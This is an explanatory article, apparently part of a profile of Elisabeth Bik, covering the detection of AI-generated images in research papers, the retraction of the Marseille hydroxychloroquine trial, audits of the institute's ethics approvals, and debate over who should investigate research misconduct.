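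In February 2024 a Frontiers journal published a review article with a drawing of a rat that had four huge testicles and an enormous penis, surrounded by nonsense labels such as "sserotgomar". The authors had disclosed that they made the figures with the image generator Midjourney. The journal retracted the article three days after publication, and the publisher told Gizmodo that the images broke its guidelines and had gone unnoticed. No experimental result depended on the drawing, but in Science Integrity Digest's *The rat with the big balls and the enormous penis* (2024), Bik was concerned that the editor and two reviewers had let it through. She argued that if they missed this, more realistic fakes had probably already entered the literature. That is a fair inference about the quality of the checks, but it doesn't show how many fakes there are.

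In the same post, she wrote that people could no longer tell a fake photo from a real one, citing a newspaper quiz. She said much the same of AI images in 2026, in a Nature article reprinted by Dementia Researcher, though an example in the article suggests a slightly weaker claim. In April 2026 the biologist Mikael Elias posted convincing western blots he had made with one short request to ChatGPT. Bik could find clues that they were fake, but said they would be easy to miss.

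Bik said that three years earlier she would have refused to use any AI tool, but that her position had since become more nuanced. She values AI translation, for instance, because English is not her first language. But she struggled to think of any case in which a researcher could acceptably present a generated image as primary evidence.

### How well people and detectors do

Recent tests mostly support her pessimism. For *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 published images of western blots and mouse tumours and had ChatGPT Images 2.0 alter each one to appear to show the opposite result. They showed all 104 images to 24 researchers with doctorates, who were right 50.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, and recognised only 38.5% of the altered images. The team had discarded failed forgeries,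 and none of the researchers had forensic training, so a specialist such as Bik might do better. The best of three commercial detectors had an area under the curve of 0.790, meaning that it would score a random altered image as more suspicious than a random authentic one 79% of the time.

Even a detector that catches nearly every fake can be useless if fakes are rare. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 generated and 48 authentic blots. The most sensitive caught 95.8% of the generated blots but also flagged 45.8% of the authentic ones. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on the prevalence *p*, the proportion of all blots that are fake:

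correct alarms = 0.958*p* / (0.958*p* + 0.458(1 − *p*))

If one blot in 200 is fake, about 1% of the blots the detector flags would be fake. Among 1,000 blots, it would flag all or nearly all of the five fakes, along with about 456 genuine ones. An editor who acted on those flags would mostly be accusing innocent people.

Those detectors were general-purpose tools, but the programs that publishers use may also have trouble with unfamiliar fakes. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GAN-Blot*, submitted a small set of synthetic blots to Imagetwin and Proofig, and neither program flagged any. The test was hard because the blots came from the team's own new generator. In a larger test of six general detectors, the best caught only 18.9% of 360 synthetic blots that had passed a visual inspection. It wrongly flagged a larger share of cropped authentic blots, 34.4%.

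In *AI-Generated Image Detection*, Proofig advertises far better results, claiming that its detector catches 95.41% of AI-generated microscope images and wrongly flags 0.0093% of real ones. At those rates, if one image in 200 were AI-generated, about 98% of flagged images would be fake. The two sets of results could both be accurate if they involve different generators. In *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on scientific figures from Google's Nano Banana. It recognised 97.57% of other figures from the same generator, but only 28.40% of those from an OpenAI model. A detector's score on familiar generators is therefore a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

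AI-generated images are even harder to detect after publication. Bik told Times Higher Education in August 2026 that journals compress images heavily, which removes much of the fine detail a detector needs. She said current tools may miss a generated image and wrongly flag low-contrast photographs from older papers.

### Where an image came from

Even a perfect detector of AI-generated images could not establish whether a researcher had committed fraud. Jinjin Gu, a computer scientist at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, told Times Higher Education that "detecting AI involvement is not the same as detecting fraud". If a researcher uses AI to remove noise from a real photograph or fill in a corner, it is unclear whether the image counts as AI-generated. Someone can also fake a result with ordinary editing software, without using AI.

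In April 2026, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a study because the numbers on a tape measure in a photograph were wrong. One author said on PubPeer that they had used an AI tool to move the tape, which was badly placed during an emergency procedure. A detector might well have found the AI editing, but the editors could not have used it to check whether the explanation was true.

Gu would rather have journals establish where an image came from. Luo and colleagues similarly propose that journals demand uncropped original images at submission, check the data that cameras store with each file, and ask reviewers to look for biological implausibilities, such as a protein at the wrong molecular weight. Bik also wants journals to require raw data, and advises researchers to keep their instrument logs and original files. After critics found traces of a splice in a figure from a paper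 she had co-authored, she and her colleagues had to look for the original data themselves. They found much of it and worked with the journal on a correction.

For now, requesting raw files is also a practical test for AI-generated images, because according to Bik, image generators still have difficulty producing large, high-resolution originals. This may change. Bik can only ask authors for their files, whereas a journal editor can refuse to publish without them.

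## The dispute with the Marseille institute, and public recognition

Bik's best-known dispute began with a drug trial whose evidence was a table of test results rather than a photograph. The trial came from the Institut Hospitalo-Universitaire Méditerranée Infection, an infectious-disease centre in Marseille with more than 700 staff. The microbiologist Didier Raoult directed the institute at the time.

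### The hydroxychloroquine trial

In March 2020 doctors had no proven drug against COVID-19. *Hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin as a treatment of COVID-19* (Gautret, Lagier and colleagues, 2020) reported a trial of hydroxychloroquine, a drug normally prescribed for malaria and lupus. Raoult was the senior author. The team offered patients in Marseille 600 mg a day for ten days. The controls were Marseille patients who refused the drug or could not safely take it, and patients at hospitals in Nice, Avignon and Briançon. The main outcome was whether a patient's nasal swab was negative six days after joining the study, using a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material.

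On day 6, 14 of 20 treated patients (70%) tested negative, compared with two of 16 controls (12.5%). Six of the treated patients had also received the antibiotic azithromycin, and all six tested negative, although one was positive again two days later. The authors acknowledged that the trial was small, follow-up was short and six patients had dropped out, but they still recommended the two drugs for COVID-19 patients. Raoult promoted the treatment on television and social media, and Donald Trump, then US president, also promoted it.

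Bik set out her objections on 24 March 2020 in *Thoughts on the Gautret et al. paper about Hydroxychloroquine and Azithromycin treatment*, published on Science Integrity Digest. The researchers had not assigned patients to the two groups at random, and the groups differed in age, hospital and possibly health. Some controls seemed to have had a different PCR test, and several had no test on day 6. Gautret and colleagues explained that they counted an untested day as positive if the tests before and after it were positive. For day 6, that rule works only if the patient was tested again later.

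Her most quoted point was that the analysis excluded six of the 26 patients who started hydroxychloroquine. Three had gone to intensive care, one had died, one had stopped because of nausea and one had left the hospital. None of the controls dropped out. Excluding these patients made the drug look better, but it does not account for the whole result. If all six count as failures, 14 of 26 treated patients (54%) cleared the virus, still a far higher share than among the controls. Bik's own post linked to a reanalysis that put four of them back and still found a significant difference. The mismatch between the groups is the more serious fault, because nobody can tell whether the drug, the hospital or the testing produced the difference. Swab results are also a poor measure of how ill a patient is, and the patient who died had tested negative the day before.

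Bik also questioned the dates. The authors received ethical approval on 6 March and submitted the paper on 16 March, yet they described a 14-day follow-up. She allowed that the timeline might be sound, since the paper showed only six days of data. But a patient with a day-6 result by 16 March must have joined by 10 March, so the authors had at most five days after approval to recruit patients. The trial's public registration listed tests on day 7, not day 6, and she asked whether the day-7 results had looked worse.

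The *International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents* had accepted the paper within a day, and the journal's editor-in-chief, Jean-Marc Rolain, was a co-author. Bik compared this to letting a student grade their own paper.

The International Society of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy (ISAC), which owns the journal jointly with the publisher Elsevier, replied on 3 April. In the statements collected in ISAC's *Gautret et al investigation* (2020), the society agreed that the article fell below its expected standard, especially in explaining how patients were selected. But it said that an associate editor had handled the peer review and that Rolain had taken no part in it. This answers the charge that Rolain reviewed his own paper. It was still awkward for an associate editor to judge the work of his editor-in-chief, and the reply doesn't explain how anyone could properly review a clinical trial in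 a day.

The owners then commissioned an outside review and published it in July. The reviewer found "major methodological shortcomings" and called the study "fully irresponsible", but the journal did not retract it, as Retraction Watch's *French hydroxychloroquine study has major methodological shortcomings and is fully irresponsible* (2020) reported.

The institute's second study had no control group, which Raoult defended on ethical grounds. According to Bik's summary in Science Integrity Digest's *An observational study without a control group* (2020), he thought it would be wrong to withhold a working drug from a sick patient. But this argument assumes that the drug works, which is what a control group is used to test. On 5 June 2020 the leaders of RECOVERY, a large British trial, announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, according to *COVID-19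 therapeutics*.

### The complaint and the retraction

Bik went on to examine other papers from the institute. In spring 2021 Raoult and another scientist whose work she had criticised filed a criminal complaint against her with Marseille prosecutors. They accused her of threats, extortion and blackmail, according to Chemistry World's *Integrity specialist has no case to answer over blackmail, extortion allegations*. Raoult also threatened legal action against Boris Barbour, who runs PubPeer, the World Socialist Web Site (2021) reported.

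The threat brought Bik a lot of support. More than 2,200 scientists eventually signed an open letter defending scientific whistleblowers, and 30 learned societies backed it. The French association Citizen4Science collected over 3,000 signatures for a petition asking the authorities to act against the harassment of people who defend research integrity. Many scientists objected to settling such a dispute through the criminal law, though their signatures are not evidence about the papers themselves.

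The complaint remained unresolved for about three years. On 25 April 2024, Bik posted a letter from the Marseille prosecutors, who had concluded that there was not enough evidence to pursue the accusations. She told Chemistry World that she was relieved.

Meanwhile she and other critics kept pressing for a retraction. In a 2023 letter in the journal *Therapies*, they pointed out that the researchers had used different cutoffs for a positive PCR test in the treated and control groups. This objection is more serious than the one about dropouts, because different cutoffs could make one group look cured sooner even if the drug did nothing. In June 2024, Costagliola, Bik and colleagues wrote again to ask why nobody had acted.

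Elsevier and the society retracted the trial on 17 December 2024, almost five years after publication. Portside's *Infamous Paper That Popularized Unproven COVID-19 Treatment Finally Retracted*, reprinted from *Science*, reports that they did so because they could not establish that the researchers had ethical approval before they began recruiting, or that patients had given informed consent to take azithromycin, which was not part of standard care for COVID-19 in France. They also could not confirm that all the patients had joined early enough for their results to be in the manuscript, according to Seenthis' *Controversial COVID study that promoted unproven treatment retracted after four-year saga*. Bik had questioned the dates in her first post.

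Three of the authors had expressed doubts about the method and conclusions and asked to have their names removed. Gautret and several others disagreed with the retraction. Raoult did not reply to the investigators. By then other researchers had cited the paper thousands of times, and the French Society of Pharmacology and Therapeutics said millions of people had taken the drug unnecessarily.

### Ethics approvals at the institute

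In August 2021 Bik had written about a different problem in the institute's papers, the ethical approval of research on vulnerable people such as the homeless. French law does not require independent committee approval for a study that uses only data or samples from ordinary care. Researchers need advance approval from a regional committee independent of their institution if they take extra samples, recruit healthy volunteers or test a treatment outside standard care. The Marseille institute often relied on its own committee instead.

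Her post helped prompt a larger investigation, which she did not co-author. Frank, Florens and colleagues questioned 456 of the institute's papers in *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals* (2023). They found the same approval number, 09-022, in 248 of them, although the papers described different patients and samples from countries including France, Gabon and Saudi Arabia. Researchers may reuse an approval if it covers all the work, but the team had only an outline of this one. Of the 85 journals they contacted, 19 had replied.

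Bik did join the follow-up, *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance in publications* (Frank, Bik and colleagues, 2026). The team assessed 2,674 of the institute's publications, of which 1,807 reported research on people. They checked these against French law and the Declaration of Helsinki, the international code of ethics for medical research. They judged 871 papers problematic and reported them all to the journals. Editors cleared some, and the team accepted the editors' reasons in 18 cases, which left 853 papers with ethical or legal concerns.

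Ethics approval went unmentioned in 343 papers. In 426, samples came from healthy volunteers, who were not receiving care that would have required sampling. In 194, there was research abroad but no mention of local approval, and in at least 75 the approval seemed to have come after the work began. These groups can overlap.

The 853 papers cited 68 approvals, and the team obtained 23 of them, partly through France's procedure for public access to official documents. Those 23 were cited in 374 papers. In at least 304 of those papers (81.3%), the researchers described samples or procedures outside the approval they cited.

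Approval 09-022, which by then appeared in 258 papers, allowed researchers to grow bacteria from stool samples already in a hospital laboratory, but not to collect new samples for research. Yet researchers cited it for vaginal swabs, urine and breast milk. The team thought that only 15 of the 258 papers might be compatible with it. A paper on hydroxychloroquine in 80 COVID-19 patients cited an approval for a study of self-medication in general practice.

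The study has limits. The team did not preregister it, so readers cannot check whether the criteria changed along the way. Two people checked only some of the cases, though when they disagreed, the team kept the milder judgement. The team concentrated on obtaining the most frequently cited approvals, so the 81.3% figure may not hold for the other 45. One passage of the paper also gives 283 mismatched papers instead of 304, without explaining the difference. The lower count would reduce the share to 75.7%, still a large majority.

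Frank and colleagues, including Bik, were also parties to the dispute. Raoult had tried to have Bik prosecuted, and several of her co-authors had campaigned for retractions for years. An ethics committee at Aix-Marseille University, the institute's partner, had examined 269 of the papers and found possible problems in only two. The group's involvement in the dispute shows in its response to this review, which it dismissed partly because of the review leader's views on vaccines. That does not answer the committee's findings. The group also pointed out, more convincingly, that journals had already retracted 11 of the 269.

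Bodies with less at stake reached similar conclusions. A report the university commissioned on eight papers found that seven did not comply with French law and that the eighth cited the wrong ethics decision. Journals have retracted all eight. French government inspectors found that the institute's ethics committee consisted of six people who were close to the institute or had an interest in its research. In July 2025 a Frontiers journal retracted a gut bacteria paper whose approval number had appeared in dozens of unrelated studies. The journal said in its notice, *Retraction* (2025), that neither the authors nor the university's representative could resolve all its concerns.

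By 12 April 2026, journals had retracted 64 of the institute's papers and issued expressions of concern about 270. Elsevier had issued 170 of the 270, and its investigation was still under way. At least 519 of the 853 papers had neither notice. A missing ethics approval does not make a result false. Frank and colleagues said that in their 2023 study they had judged the papers' ethics, not the validity of their contents.

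### Who should investigate

The Marseille case left Bik with little faith in institutions that examine their own work. Times Higher Education's *Universities unable to investigate misconduct of top staff* (2026) reports a June 2026 talk in which she said that universities can investigate graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but that outsiders should investigate professors and senior managers because the university has too many conflicts of interest. She suggested panels of semi-retired scientists, since working professors can take months to find a date for a meeting. She has a stake in the proposal, as she said she would like to do this work herself and be paid for it.

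She had made a similar case in *Academic Research Integrity Investigations Must be Independent, Fair, and Timely* (Schrag, Patrick and Bik, 2025). The paper argued that a university risks its reputation and its money if it finds misconduct, and that independent specialists should handle large cases, normally within a year, and publish the results. Some evidence suggests that universities are slow and secretive. In 2017, Grey, Bolland and colleagues raised concerns with four institutions about more than 200 publications. By November 2018, three had sent them reports, only one of which was public, according to *Quality of reports of investigations of research integrity by academic institutions* (2019).

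Bik's main example in the 2026 talk was Marc Tessier-Lavigne, a neuroscientist and former president of Stanford University. Commenters on PubPeer had questioned images in his papers for at least seven years before *The Stanford Daily*, the student newspaper, reported the concerns in November 2022. Bik reviewed four of the papers for the newspaper, according to The Scientist's *Stanford President's Past Research Under Investigation*. Theo Baker, the student reporter, later called her "the foremost research misconduct investigator of this type", quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Science and Truth* (2023).

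In July 2023, a scientific panel that had examined 12 papers reported that other people in Tessier-Lavigne's laboratory had manipulated data. It found no evidence that he had done so or had knowingly allowed it, but it found that he had done too little to correct the record. In Stanford University's *President's message to the Stanford community* (2023), Tessier-Lavigne wrote that he had known for some time of problems in four of the five papers on which he was a principal author. He denied any fraud or unethical conduct, and resigned as president.

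The Stanford inquiry is an imperfect example of a university investigating itself. Stanford's trustees formed a special committee, but an outside law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, led the inquiry with a panel of eminent scientists, Courthouse News reported. Although the trustees commissioned it, the arrangement was already close to what Bik recommends. However, according to Times Higher Education, non-disclosure agreements prevented many witnesses from testifying. Bringing in outsiders does not solve that problem unless they also have the power to hear everyone.

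The best argument against her position comes from Thaler, Simon and Forquer, lawyers who defend scientists accused of misconduct. Writing about the same case in *The Scandal That Shouldn't Be*, they object that Stanford bypassed the established process, in which a university investigates in confidence and the public learns a scientist's name only if the federal Office of Research Integrity finds misconduct. Tessier-Lavigne was publicly disgraced even though the panel cleared him of misconduct. They fear that such publicity makes other scientists afraid to correct honest mistakes. They also point out that only 26 of the 245 cases the federal office closed over three years ended in a finding of misconduct.

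The worry about innocent people is serious, and Bik shared it when she began full-time work in 2019. But the low number of findings could mean either that most of the accused are innocent or that universities investigate badly. Confidentiality was also hardly possible for a university president whose critics had been posting in public for years. The lawyers' objection is strongest against publishing every result, as Bik and her co-authors propose, and weaker against using outside investigators, who could also work confidentially.

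*Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud* proposes a compromise in which universities would remain responsible for questions of fraud, but under a common and transparent procedure, and research funders would pay for their own independent investigations.

### Honours and criticism

Bik received the John Maddox Prize in 2021 for "exposing widespread threats to research integrity in scientific papers". In 2024 the Einstein Foundation in Berlin gave her its individual award for identifying misconduct and potential fraud, and for "highlighting science's problems policing itself". She used the prize money to set up a $200,000 fund for other investigators. The University of Bern awarded her an honorary doctorate in 2025.

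The fund belongs to the Center for Scientific Integrity, the parent organisation of Retraction Watch, and her co-author Ferric Fang sits on its board. Retraction Watch discloses his role, which is relevant to the site's often friendly coverage of Bik.

Some critics accuse her of targeted attacks on particular scientists. When Retraction Watch asked in April 2026 how this affected her, she said she worried about her safety, especially when people tagged her family in posts. Critics also write to the organisers of her talks and call her a fraud. She said one benefit was that people could see the personal toll of the work. None of this rebuts the accusation. She did return to the Marseille institute's papers repeatedly, but the university's report and the government inspection suggest she had good reasons.

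Critics have also examined Bik's own papers and found the splice that led to the recent correction. Bik said that someone had left out one group of samples, leaving a trace of the join, but that nobody had tried to change the result. She had not counted splices in the 2016 survey either, so she was holding herself to the same standard. "I criticize others, people can criticize me," she said, though she felt sorry for the co-authors who had to spend time on it.

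The third criticism is about the effect of her work on public trust. Some people cite cases like those she reports as proof that all science is fraudulent. Bik called this "the wrong conclusion" and compared a bad paper to one rotten apple in a fruit basket. She wants journals to screen papers better before publication, and says she does the work because she loves science.
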